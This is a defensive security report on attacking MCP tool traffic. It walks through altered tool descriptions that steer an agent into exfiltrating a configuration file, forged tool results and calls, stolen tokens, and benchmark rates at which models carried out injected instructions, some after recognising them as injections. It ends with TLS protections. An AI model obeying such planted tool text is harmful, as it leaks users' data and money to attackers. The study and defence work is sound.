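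An attacker can deceive the model by altering tool descriptions and tool results. Altered calls and stolen tokens deceive the server instead, so the model's ability to recognise deception does not protect against them.

### Altered tool descriptions

An attacker who alters a tool description can influence which tool the model calls and what it puts in the call.

Suppose the employee in the supplier example has also connected a file server, which runs on the laptop and uses no network. The attacker alters the supplier server's reply to `tools/list`, adding a text input to `get_supplier` and a false statement in its description that the lookup needs the contents of a certain configuration file. If the model acts on this, the client requests the file from the file server and puts its contents into an ordinary supplier lookup. That request travels over plain HTTP, so the attacker can copy the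 contents, remove the extra input and forward the rest. The real server receives a normal request, and the employee gets the right account number.

The file server worked correctly, and the attacker never touched its connection. The attack works because the host puts tool descriptions from all connected servers into the same context. Maloyan and Namiot point out that this context doesn't track which server each piece of text came from. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) describes an attacker who picks a popular tool on a trusted server and writes a malicious tool description to target it. One plain HTTP connection can therefore expose data that the user reaches through well-protected connections.

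Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested this arrangement in July 2026. They connected agents to an honest server with five tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server whose tools carried hidden instructions. They also planted a secret in a shared folder and set up a separate web server to receive stolen data. Only the honest server's tools could send requests to that web server. Of 9,720 combinations of model, software framework and attack, 742 ended with such a request, and 255 of those requests contained the secret.

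Maloyan and Namiot measured how often an attack spread from one server to another on older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It succeeded in 61.3% of cases with MCP and 19.7% when they connected equivalent tools without it. Asking the user before any data passed between servers cut the MCP rate to 31.7%, and the agents still completed 87.4% of their normal tasks, down from 94.2%. Banning such transfers cut the rate to 8.7%, but the agents completed only 61.8% of tasks because much useful work involves moving data between tools.

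An altered description lasts as long as the client keeps the tool list. The frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study request the list at most once per session, so one altered reply can affect every question until the session ends. The altered description may last longer under the current revision of MCP, because Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to send a hint about how long the client may keep the list. The Python SDK sets this time to zero by default, and clients may ignore the hint, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. But the hint arrives in the same reply as the descriptions, so an attacker who alters the descriptions can also lengthen the time.

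Another hint controls whether different users may share a stored copy. Some companies put a gateway between their staff and a tool server. If the gateway stores tool lists, an attacker between it and the server could change this hint so that everyone who uses the gateway gets the altered list.

A stored list can also outlast the attacker's access to the network. Once the employee takes the laptop home, the attacker can no longer read the supplier lookups, but the altered description might instead lead the model to send data out through an email or web tool.

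### Why approval prompts miss it

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes human approval of tool calls as the main, and often the only, defence against harmful agent actions. However, an approval prompt shows the proposed call, not the malicious text in the tool description that led to it.

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined seven clients in November 2025. Some showed tool descriptions on a settings page during setup, but users typically didn't see the full text when a tool ran. Claude Desktop and the programming assistant Cline listed every input in the approval prompt, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. In one test, a tool for adding two numbers had an extra input for the contents of private files, and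 the stolen text sat outside the visible part of the prompt. Huang and colleagues also warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts approve them without reading.

In the supplier example, the employee would see a request to look up Norvik Paper, which is what they asked for. The application might also ask permission to read the configuration file, but the employee could easily mistake that for a preparatory step.

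*ChainWatch* (2026) notes that a server can change a tool's definition after the user has approved it, and that clients have no built-in way to detect this. Reading every description during setup therefore doesn't protect the user from later changes. An attacker who gets onto the network weeks after setup can exploit the same gap.

A client could store a fingerprint of each description and warn the user when it changes. Shaikh and Montaruli inspected the code of eleven frameworks, plus a direct connection to OpenAI's API for comparison, and found that none did. Fingerprints also don't help if the attacker alters the first list the client receives, because the client then stores the fingerprint of the false description and warns the user only when the real one appears.

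Checking descriptions for suspicious wording helps somewhat. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that rejected 20 of their 45 attacks, but it also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, most of which mentioned another tool for a good reason. The attacks it missed included instructions phrased as company policy or written in another language, and malicious text that arrived in a tool's result.

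### Altered tool results

An altered result can contain a false fact, an instruction or both. The false account number for Norvik Paper is a false fact that deceives the model and then the employee, and the attacker receives a payment. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) gives the example of a safety check whose answer changes from true to false, which leads the agent to make the wrong decision. A message with only a false fact contains no instruction for the model to refuse, so the model could catch the error only by comparing it with another source.

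An instruction in a tool's result works much like one in its description, but the model reads it only after the tool has run. An attacker could use it to tell the model to look up other records and send them somewhere. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks using manipulated tool responses succeeded in 52.1% of cases with MCP, compared with 28.4% when equivalent tools were connected without it, again on older models.

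The altered result normally stays in the model's context for the rest of the conversation. A lookup in a new conversation would return the correct account number if the attacker were no longer on the path. The effect lasts longer if the agent has saved the false number in a document, a draft payment or a memory that it reads in later conversations. Gaire and colleagues describe malicious content that persists between sessions and spreads between agents through shared files.

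### Altered calls

An attacker can alter the arguments of a call, and the server carries out the altered request if the employee has permission to make it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* lists replaced file paths and identifiers as typical changes.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to archive the record of a supplier that has closed. The attacker changes the supplier's number in the call, and the server archives Norvik Paper's record instead. The server's reply names Norvik Paper, which might reveal the change, so the attacker replaces that name with the closed supplier's. The assistant then reports that it has archived the right record. In the main dataset of *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, 81.9% of attacks manipulated both inputs and outputs.

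An altered call that only reads data affects one answer, although it may give the attacker a record that the employee never requested. If the altered call edits or deletes data, the damage lasts until someone notices and repairs it, which could take a while. The server's log contains only the altered call, and *ChainWatch* notes that MCP doesn't require anyone to log tool calls, so the company may have no client log to compare it with.

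### Copied access tokens

An attacker who copies a single request gets the access token in it, and the server then accepts the attacker as the employee.

The attacker can now call any tool the token permits, from their own computer and at any time. No approval prompt appears, because the employee's application isn't involved. The token never passes through the model either, so the model's resistance to manipulation offers no protection. The server logs the calls under the employee's account, and if the attacker is on the same office network, the network address may look ordinary too.

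How long an attacker can use a stolen credential depends on when it expires. A token that expires after an hour is useful for up to an hour, but an attacker who is still intercepting traffic can copy its replacement. They normally can't copy the refresh token this way, because the client sends it to the login server, which must use HTTPS. An API key with no expiry date works until someone replaces it, even if the employee never uses the unsafe network again.

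Huang and colleagues scored 57 threats to MCP systems on a 50-point scale. They gave eavesdropping on access tokens 33 ("high") and malicious tool descriptions 46.5 ("critical"). These scores are judgements, and for tokens they assumed that the thief obtains non-sensitive data and affects few users. A token that lets its holder edit suppliers' bank details would deserve a higher score.

### What tests with malicious servers show

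Yang and colleagues' MCPSecBench, whose man-in-the-middle test succeeded in every run, also measured how often malicious content from a server or a file achieved its purpose. These are the success rates on the three platforms without added protection:

| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool changed after the user has approved it | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
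| Indirect prompt injection | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |

Yang and colleagues use "tool poisoning" narrowly in this benchmark. They added a malicious tool whose description closely matched the user's request, and the model chose it over the harmless alternative. The description needed no obviously improper instruction, which may be why two add-on protections hardly helped. With either one on, the attack still succeeded in at least 86.7% of runs on every platform.

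In the second attack, a server behaved normally at first, then started stealing data. Yang and colleagues conclude that the applications checked the server at the start and trusted it from then on.

For indirect prompt injection, Yang and colleagues hid an instruction in a text file and asked the model to process the file. The low success rates make the applications look safer than they were. Of the 45 runs across the three platforms, 36 failed, but only 2 were refusals, both on Claude Desktop. They say that many attempts failed because of file path errors, where the application tried to carry out the hidden instruction but couldn't find the file it needed. These errors explain OpenAI's 0% success rate, since none of its runs ended in a refusal.

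None of these three tests altered a message in transit, so applying the results to a man-in-the-middle attack is an inference. The inference is reasonable, as it was for the login flaws, because the client receives the same bytes either way. Shaikh and Montaruli also ran their servers locally over stdio, but they note that the malicious fields would travel inside the same JSON over HTTP.

Someone who runs a malicious server must first persuade the user to add it, whereas an attacker on the network uses a server the user already trusts. The network attacker can also add a new tool to the genuine server's list, but must then keep intercepting traffic to answer calls to that tool, because the real server doesn't have it. The exact percentages may therefore differ for messages altered in transit.

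### Whether newer models resist better

Some newer models resist known attacks much better than the ones Yang and colleagues tested. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same 45 attacks on 18 models and counted an attack as successful if the agent actually made a harmful call, such as reading the planted file or trying to contact the attacker's address. Across all models, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the rates varied widely:

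| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The newer Claude models did far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, and the fairly small Gemma 3 27B beat GPT-5.5, so a newer or larger model isn't always safer. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause of these differences is how much effort each company puts into training its models to resist.

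*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that in MCPTox, an earlier benchmark of malicious tool descriptions based on 45 real servers, more capable models were often easier to exploit. According to Huang and colleagues, every model in that benchmark refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. By contrast, in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 runs, citing the malicious description.

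Recognising an attack doesn't always stop a model from carrying it out. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly labelled the text a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

The type of attack also matters. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older and newer models on WebMCP, a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Of five attacks that relied on the wording of a description, three were less effective on the newer models and two were equally effective. Two attacks that relied only on the presence of a malicious tool still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time. This fits the MCPSecBench result, in which the malicious tool looked like the best one for the job.

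Shaikh and Montaruli's low rates may also understate how often a real network attack would succeed. They used published techniques, which may have appeared in some models' training data, and gave every model the same text. An attacker on the path can see which calls the client makes after each altered message and adjust the wording until the attack works. The study also measured only data theft, so it doesn't show how often a model would repeat a false account number.

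Researchers disagree about how much the application around the model matters. Huang and colleagues say that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the same model gave different results in different clients. Shaikh and Montaruli found that the model accounted for most of the variation, and nine of their twelve setups had success rates between 23% and 26%. The two studies tested different kinds of software. Huang and colleagues compared finished applications, with their approval prompts and warnings, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most of them, so their results show little about differences between models. Shaikh and Montaruli tested the frameworks that developers use to build agents, with no user present to refuse a call. A company that builds its own agent on one of these frameworks gets no deliberate protection against malicious descriptions unless its developers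 add some.

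## How many tool servers are exposed, and has this attack been used?

The danger from altered messages depends on how many tool servers people reach over plain HTTP and whether attackers target them. Security researchers have counted tool servers many times since 2025, but most of these researchers aimed to measure something other than encryption.

Reports about "exposed" servers often conflate three properties. A server is reachable if anyone on the internet can connect to it. It lacks authentication if it answers requests without checking who sent them. It lacks encryption if its messages travel over plain HTTP. Only the lack of encryption lets someone on the network path read and change the messages.

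A server can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a software company may let anyone query its public documentation over HTTPS. That server is reachable and lacks authentication, but an attacker on the network path can't alter its answers. An office server may be unreachable from outside and require an access token, but if it uses plain HTTP, an attacker on the office network can copy the token.

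### Counts of public servers

In most scans, researchers collect addresses that might belong to tool servers, then send each one an opening MCP message and keep those that give a valid reply.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found candidate servers through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. This team is not the one behind the Wi-Fi research. *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg's study for the security company Knostic, also used Shodan. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* used the company's own internet scanner. Cruz's study for the security company Bitsight, *It's 2 AM. Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, looked for telltale host names and HTTP headers. SiliconANGLE (2025) covered Bitsight's findings that December.

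*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources, including software registries and MCP directories. *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* (Aleinikov, 2026) used data from AllMCPs, a directory that tests the servers it lists. The security company TrendAI published two scans, *MCP Security* and *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*.

| Source | Date | Servers | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
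| Goldberg | 2025 | 1,862 | Reachable; all 119 in a hand-checked sample listed their tools without authentication |
| TrendAI, first scan | July 2025 | 492 | No authentication and no encryption |
| Cruz | December 2025 | About 1,000 | Reachable without authorization |
| TrendAI, second scan | April 2026 | 1,467 | "Exposed", with no separate figure for encryption |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | Reachable without authentication |
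| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 | Reachable; 40.55% had no authentication |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640, of which 414 tested | Reachable; 91.8% of those tested had no OAuth |
| Aleinikov | 30 November 2026 | 8,774 | Listed in a directory; 53% listed their tools without authentication |

Some of these dates are publication dates, and the scans themselves may be older.

These counts don't show how quickly the number of servers grew. Censys had found more than 21,000 by 6 May, eight days after the figure in the table, but it had only started looking on 24 April, so some of the increase was probably servers that already existed. Many servers also come and go quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later.

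Padilla's 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, but some of those ask for an API key or a fixed token instead. In the one run for which Padilla reports the number, 106 of 464 servers (about 23%) let callers use tools with no credential. Similarly, about 70% of the servers in the data from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues had no OAuth, but 29% of the total used keys or fixed tokens, which leaves the 40.55% in the table that used none of these.

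A server that lists its tools to anyone may still refuse to run them. Censys read the lists without calling any tools, and notes that some servers could be dummies or require a token later. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues checked a random sample of the unauthenticated servers they found. Most were tests or demonstrations, but one, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records.

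### The missing figure for plain HTTP

None of this gives a sound estimate of how many tool servers or connections use plain HTTP. The closest figure is the 492 servers from TrendAI's first scan, but TrendAI doesn't say how many servers it checked, so the number can't be turned into a percentage. The count also leaves out servers that have authentication but no encryption, which are the ones where an eavesdropper could steal a token.

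TrendAI compares the later 1,467 servers directly with the earlier 492 but doesn't say whether all of the newer group lacked encryption. It reports that 1,227 of the 1,467 used an outdated MCP transport based on server-sent events (SSE), a way of streaming messages over the web. That transport can run over HTTPS or plain HTTP, so its use doesn't show whether a server's traffic was encrypted.

Censys reached 61.5% of the servers it found by IP address alone, while the rest responded only when the scanner supplied a host name. This split doesn't show how many servers use TLS. Although certificates usually name a host, a server can also offer TLS at a bare IP address. The second group includes servers that read the name from an ordinary HTTP header, which works without TLS.

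To avoid duplicates, Padilla's method treats the `http` and `https` versions of an address as the same server before counting, so its count doesn't separate the two. Also, one of the eleven sources is a public log of newly issued certificates, which can only include servers that have a certificate.

*Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL* (joelverhagen, 2025), a code change from November 2025, made HTTPS compulsory for remote addresses in the official MCP registry, a public list of tool servers. The developer noted that every remote address in the registry already used HTTPS. This does not cover servers that companies set up for their own staff and never listed anywhere.

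Attackers could also exploit outdated registry listings. Ox Security examined 5,095 host names from three registries and found that over 2% no longer led anywhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Some of those names were for sale. A buyer could impersonate the old server without intercepting any traffic, and could get a valid certificate for the name.

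### Why scans miss office and home networks

An internet scanner can't connect to a server behind an office firewall or a home router. Knostic and Cruz both say many more servers may be running on private networks, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues exclude such networks from their study. TrendAI says interception is a bigger risk in on-premises deployments (those on an organisation's own equipment), but gives no data for this.

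Encryption is probably less common on internal company networks than on the public internet. Padilla describes the typical remote tool server as an HTTPS service on a cloud platform, such as Vercel or Railway, which provides the public host name. Someone who starts a tool server on an office machine has to arrange a host name and certificate themselves. This is an inference from how people deploy servers, and a survey inside companies could disprove it.

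The only figure for local networks comes from Backslash Security, which analysed 7,000 MCP servers in June 2025 and found hundreds open to anyone on the same local network, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Backslash named the problem "NeighborJack". Akamai describes a real case in which a tool server for the Pinot database, in versions before 2.0.0, listened on all network interfaces whenever the user turned on HTTP.

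NeighborJack concerns who can connect to a server, so even this isn't a count of unencrypted traffic. If an exposed server has no authentication, a neighbour on the network can request its data directly. Interception becomes useful when the server requires a token, or when the neighbour wants to feed false answers to a colleague.

Scans also miss part of the risk because they test servers, while the attack takes place on the connection between client and server. The attacker may be in the same café as the client, thousands of kilometres from the server. Some servers accept both `http` and `https`, so the address in the client's configuration determines whether the traffic is protected. Scanners can't see that configuration, but an organisation can search its staff's MCP configuration files for addresses that start with `http://` and point to another computer. This would measure its own risk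 better than any of the published scans.

### What clients do with an http address

Client programs could prevent many of these connections by refusing plain HTTP, as mcp-remote now does unless the user adds `--allow-http`. A similar program, described in hyper-mcp-rs' *hyper-mcp-remote 0.2.0*, has the same option but doesn't require it for loopback addresses. In both, a user who types `http` instead of `https` by mistake gets an error rather than an unencrypted connection.

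The instructions for mcp-remote's `--allow-http` option limit it to secure private networks, which steers people towards using it for internal servers. *add --allow-http flag*, the code change that introduced the option, gives a sample configuration for `http://internal-service.vpc/sse`, and a recent copy of *MCP Remote* still includes the sample. A third-party setup guide, *Bridging Local MCP Clients to Remote Servers with mcp-remote*, repeats the restriction.

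Such a warning may achieve little. Lunar.dev's guide uses a public address in its sample, and a user in a hurry is more likely to copy the sample than to read the advice around it. The option also stays in the configuration file when the user connects the laptop to a less safe network.

Many applications now connect to remote servers without a program like mcp-remote, and there appears to be no published comparison of whether they refuse an `http` address, warn about it or accept it silently. Demonstrations don't settle the question. For example, Cruz connects Google's Gemini CLI to a database server at `http://localhost`, which is harmless because the traffic stays on one machine. A developer who later moves that server to another computer and changes only the host name would be relying on the client to refuse the address or warn about it.

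### Evidence of real attacks

No public report appears to describe an attacker altering a tool server's messages on a victim's network or exploiting CVE-2025-6514, the mcp-remote flaw, against a real user.

CISA's finding of no exploitation, included in MITRE's record of that flaw, is weak evidence that the flaw has gone unexploited, because the agency made it on 9 July 2025, 24 minutes after the record was published and before most attackers could have read about the flaw. The record contains no later reassessment.

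TrendAI presents no actual incident to support its claim that attackers are now targeting MCP servers connected to cloud services. It presents only flaws that its own researchers found and hypothetical scenarios. These scenarios involve breaking into servers directly, which doesn't require a position on the network path.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried this attack. The server's log would look normal, so a company that sent money to a false account number might blame a typing error or a fraudulent email. Attackers may also have had little need to intercept traffic so far, because thousands of public servers accept requests from anyone.

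### Altered software updates

Attackers have intercepted another kind of unencrypted traffic, automatic software updates. In *StormBamboo Compromises ISP to Abuse Insecure Software Update Mechanisms* (2024), Volexity, a company that investigates break-ins, documented one campaign by a Chinese hacking group it calls StormBamboo. In mid-2023 the group broke into an internet service provider and changed the DNS answers that the provider's customers received for certain update servers.

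The attackers targeted programs that checked for updates over plain HTTP and didn't properly verify the digital signature of what they downloaded. One of them, the media player 5KPlayer, fetched a small text file to check for a new version of a component. The attackers supplied their own version of the file, which listed an update and pointed to a package containing malware. Volexity at first suspected the victim's own firewall, but the false DNS answers stopped when the provider restarted parts of its network and took others offline.

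The security company ESET described a similar method in *PlushDaemon compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2025). PlushDaemon, a group that ESET considers aligned with China, installed a program on routers and similar devices, probably by using known flaws or weak passwords. The program forwarded DNS queries to a server the group controlled. If a query was for the update server of certain Chinese software, such as the Sogou Pinyin keyboard, the group's server replied with the address of a machine that delivered malware.

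Both groups put considerable effort into getting onto the network path, then altered only a few chosen replies. They looked for programs that automatically fetch something over plain HTTP and act on it without asking the user. An MCP client configured with an `http` address fits that description.

But neither campaign involved tool servers, and attacks on them would probably look different. The victim's computer runs a software update as a program, so replacing the update gives the attacker immediate control of the machine. An altered tool result is only data unless the client has a bug or the model acts on it. Popular software also has many users who contact the same few update servers, so an attacker can reuse one false reply. A company's internal tool server has its own name, its own tools and perhaps a few dozen users. Its traffic may never leave the building, in which case an attacker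 at the internet provider would not see it and would need access to the office network.

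## What does TLS stop, and what must the client check?

A client that uses plain HTTP can't tell a tool server's reply from an attacker's, because nothing in the reply depends on a secret that only the server holds. TLS adds such a secret. *RFC 8446* (Rescorla, 2018) defined TLS 1.3, the newest version. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) replaced that text in July 2026 with a minor, compatible update that also forbids the outdated versions 1.0 and 1.1.

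TLS is designed to protect a connection even when an attacker controls the whole network. Only the client and server should be able to read the data, any change to it should be detectable, and the client should know which server it has reached. But the TLS standard leaves it to other protocols to specify how a client interprets the server's certificate, and a client that gets this wrong can end up with an encrypted connection to the attacker.

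### Setting up the connection

Suppose the company in the supplier example moves its tool server to `https://suppliers.example.com/mcp`, while the attacker's device still diverts the employee's traffic.

The client first sends its half of a key exchange and a list of the encryption methods it supports. The server picks a method and sends its own half. Both sides can then compute the same secret keys, but someone who has seen only the two halves can't.

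The classic method is Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both sides know a prime number *p* and a base *g*. The client picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *gᵃ* divided by *p*. The server does the same with its own secret *b*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

$$(g^b)^a \equiv (g^a)^b \pmod p$$

With *p* = 23 and *g* = 5, a client whose secret is 7 sends 17, a server whose secret is 10 sends 9, and both compute 4. An eavesdropper who sees 17 and 9 has to work out one of the secrets, which is easy with numbers this small. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method can do this on an ordinary computer in a useful time. Most connections now use a similar calculation on elliptic curves, which needs shorter numbers.

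Rescorla forbids either side from reusing its half of the key exchange in another connection. An attacker who records the traffic and later steals the server's long-term key still can't decrypt the recording.

The key exchange doesn't identify anyone, though. The attacker's device could carry out one exchange with the laptop and another with the server. To prevent this, the server proves its identity in its next messages, which it already encrypts with the new keys:

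1. It sends its certificate, a signed statement that binds the name `suppliers.example.com` to a public key. The certificate isn't secret, so an attacker can copy it.
2. It signs the whole handshake up to this point, including both halves of the key exchange, with the private key that matches the certificate. An attacker who has only copied the certificate can't produce this signature.
3. It sends a code that it computes from the handshake and the new keys. The client computes the same code to confirm that both sides saw the same messages and have the same keys.

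The client replies with a code of its own, and the tool messages can begin.

### Protecting each message

TLS divides the traffic into records. The sender encrypts each record and attaches an authentication tag, a short value that depends on the secret key, the record's contents and its position in the stream. The receiver checks the tag before using the data and ends the connection if the tag is wrong.

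With TLS, the attacker who replaced the supplier's account number over plain HTTP sees only encrypted bytes. Changing any of them makes the record's authentication tag invalid. Repeating or reordering records also fails, because the tag depends on each record's position. The usual encryption methods have 128-bit tags, so a random guess succeeds about once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. A TCP checksum doesn't prevent tampering, because anyone can compute a valid one for altered data.

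| Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Reading messages | The key exchange, because the attacker can't compute the keys |
| Altering a request or reply | The authentication tag, because the attacker can't compute a new one |
| Altering the handshake, for example to force weaker encryption | The server's signature and the final codes, which cover the handshake messages |
| Impersonating the server | The server's signature, provided that the client checks the certificate |

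An attacker can still delay or block traffic protected by TLS. TLS also doesn't hide the length of the data, although the client and server can add padding to disguise it.

In TLS 1.3, a client that reconnects to a server can resume from the earlier connection, and the server then doesn't send its certificate again. The new connection's security depends on the earlier one, so if the client failed to check the certificate the first time, resuming doesn't give it another chance to do so.

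A resuming client can also send "early data" with its first message, before the server has replied. Rescorla warns that TLS doesn't guarantee protection against replay for this data, so an attacker who can't read it could still send the server a copy. This would matter if the data contained a tool call that prepares a payment. MCP sends every tool call as a POST request, and HTTP's rules normally keep POST requests out of early data, so a tool call should be exposed to this replay only if the client's software breaks those rules. The server's operator can remove the risk by turning early data off.

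### What the client has to check

Anyone can create a certificate with any name in it. Before the client relies on one, it has to make three checks.

- The issuer must be one the client trusts. Certificate authorities are organisations that verify who controls a name and then sign a certificate for it. The client has a list of root certificates, which belong to authorities it trusts, and follows the signatures from the server's certificate back to one of them, usually through an intermediate certificate.
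- The name must match. The client compares the host name in its configured endpoint with the names in the certificate. False DNS answers can send the client to the wrong machine but can't change the name it expects to find there.
- The dates must be valid. An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen private key.

An authority can also revoke a certificate before it expires, but many programs other than browsers don't check for this.

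These are the attacker's main options if the client makes all three checks:

| What the attacker's device presents | Why the client rejects it |
|---|---|
| A copy of the server's real certificate | The attacker can't sign the handshake |
| A home-made certificate for `suppliers.example.com` | No trusted authority issued it |
| A valid certificate for a domain that the attacker owns | The name doesn't match |
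| An expired certificate for the right name, with its stolen private key | The dates are no longer valid |

Suppose the client encrypts the connection but skips the certificate checks. The attacker's device presents a certificate the attacker made and completes a handshake with the client. It then opens a second TLS connection to the real server. It decrypts each message from one side, reads the access token, changes the account number and encrypts the result for the other side. Both connections have strong encryption, correct signatures and correct authentication tags, but the signature the client received proves only that the attacker's device holds the private key for the attacker's own certificate. The server doesn't detect the attack because in ordinary TLS it doesn't authenticate the client.

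### Verification switched off

Developers typically turn off certificate checks to get rid of an error. For example, a client may refuse an internal server's certificate because the organization issued it itself, and changing one setting makes the connection work. In Node.js, which runs mcp-remote, setting the environment variable `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED` to 0 turns off the checks by default for every connection the process makes. In Python's Requests library, the option is `verify=False`.

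Turning off certificate verification has the same effect as clicking past every future certificate warning, the mistake that the Russian router attackers relied on to read encrypted traffic. With verification off, the user sees nothing unusual, because the address still begins with `https`.

The remedy is to keep verification on and tell the client to trust the certificate's real issuer. In Node.js, the variable `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` adds an authority to the client's trusted list without removing any checks. Many AI applications store environment variables in the same configuration file as the server's address, so an organisation can search those files for both `http://` and disabled checks. It can also test that a client refuses to connect to a server whose certificate has expired, has the wrong name or comes from an untrusted issuer.

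### An http address in the settings

If the configured address begins with `http://`, the client connects without TLS. Redirecting the client to `https`, as many websites do, does not protect its access token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to include the token in every HTTP request to the server, so the first request exposes it before the server can reply. An attacker on the path can also block the redirect and answer the request instead.

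A redirect from HTTP to HTTPS can hide an incorrect `http` address in the client's settings, because the connection appears to work and nobody corrects it. A server that refuses plain HTTP makes the error visible, but it doesn't protect a token the client has already sent, so the operator should cancel any credential that arrives over plain HTTP. It is more reliable for the client to reject `http` addresses that don't point to its own computer, as mcp-remote now does by default.

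### Redirects to http

A client with a correct `https` address can still end up on plain HTTP if the server redirects it there. An attacker on the path can't insert such a redirect into a TLS connection, but a legitimate server can send one by accident. TLS often ends at a proxy, which forwards requests to the tool server over plain HTTP. If the requested path is missing its final slash, the tool server may redirect the client to a corrected address that starts with `http`, because the request reached it over HTTP.

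The client may then reveal credentials, depending on its HTTP library. Many libraries remove the standard authorization header when a redirect changes the scheme or host, but keep custom headers, which some servers use for API keys. Some redirects also make the client resend the whole request, including the tool's inputs. With any of these redirects, the attacker can write the reply.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends that clients apply the same HTTPS and address checks to redirects as to the original address. It suggests turning off automatic redirects and checking each new address before following it. This advice covers login-related addresses, but it works equally well for the tool server's endpoint. The server's operator should also configure the software behind the proxy to use the public `https` address.

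### Added root certificates and company inspection

Whoever controls a root certificate in the client's list can usually issue a certificate for any name, and the client will accept it. An attacker who persuades the employee to install a root certificate, perhaps by claiming that a hotel's Wi-Fi requires it, can therefore impersonate every server the employee uses.

Many companies add a root certificate so they can inspect their staff's encrypted traffic. The company's proxy creates a certificate for each site an employee visits, decrypts the traffic, examines it and encrypts it again for the real server. This is technically a man-in-the-middle attack with the company's permission. The proxy can read every tool call, result and access token, so anyone who breaks into it can read and change them. The client also doesn't receive the real server's certificate, so if the proxy fails to check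 it, an attacker between the proxy and the server can impersonate the server without the client detecting it.

TLS inspection can also lead employees to switch off certificate verification. Some programs use their own list of root certificates instead of the operating system's, so they reject the inspection proxy's certificates even though the browser accepts them. An employee who sees only one program fail may turn off verification in that program to get it working. The company should provide its root certificate to those programs too.

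*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2026), the draft standard behind MCP's login rules, recommends that TLS run unbroken from the client to the server. A company can come close to this by exempting its tool servers from TLS inspection. The recommendation also applies at the server's end, where TLS may stop at a proxy and the last stretch to the tool server may be plain HTTP across an office network. An attacker on that stretch can do everything that was possible without TLS. Running the proxy on the same machine as the server, or encrypting the last stretch too, prevents this.

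Companies should remove root certificates they no longer need. Some clients can also trust a root for only one server, which is much safer than trusting it for every site.

### Wrongly issued certificates

A certificate authority can make a mistake or be hacked. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar obtained a certificate for Google's domains that passed all three checks, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

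Most attackers on an office or café network can't obtain such a certificate. Before issuing one, an authority asks the applicant to place a certain value on the server or in the domain's DNS records, then looks it up over its own internet connection. Diverting traffic from an employee's laptop doesn't affect that lookup. However, an attacker who has broken into the company's DNS account could pass the test, and one who controls the network around a public server might too. Authorities now check from several places to make the network attack harder.

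The company can add a DNS record that names the authorities it uses, and other authorities must refuse to issue certificates for that domain. It can also watch the public logs in which authorities record new certificates, which lets it discover a false certificate after it has been issued and ask for its revocation. The major browsers reject certificates that are missing from the logs, but most HTTP libraries don't check. A valid certificate also doesn't show that the user chose the right name, since an impostor can get one for a similar name.

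### HSTS and certificate pinning

Shen and colleagues list two further protections in their catalogue of MCP threats, HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) and certificate pinning. With HSTS, the server sends a header that requires the client to use only HTTPS for that hostname from then on. A client that uses pinning accepts only a particular certificate or key that it has stored.

HSTS was made for browsers, which store the header and convert later `http` links to `https`. Most HTTP libraries ignore it. A client that supported it would still be unprotected until its first secure visit, and HSTS doesn't apply to endpoints given as IP addresses. In an MCP setup, it mainly helps at the login page, which the user opens in a browser. An `https` address in the configuration does more to protect the tool messages. HSTS is easy to add, but it commits the server to HTTPS for as long as the header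 specifies. If the header also covers subdomains, browsers can no longer open internal sites there that still use plain HTTP.

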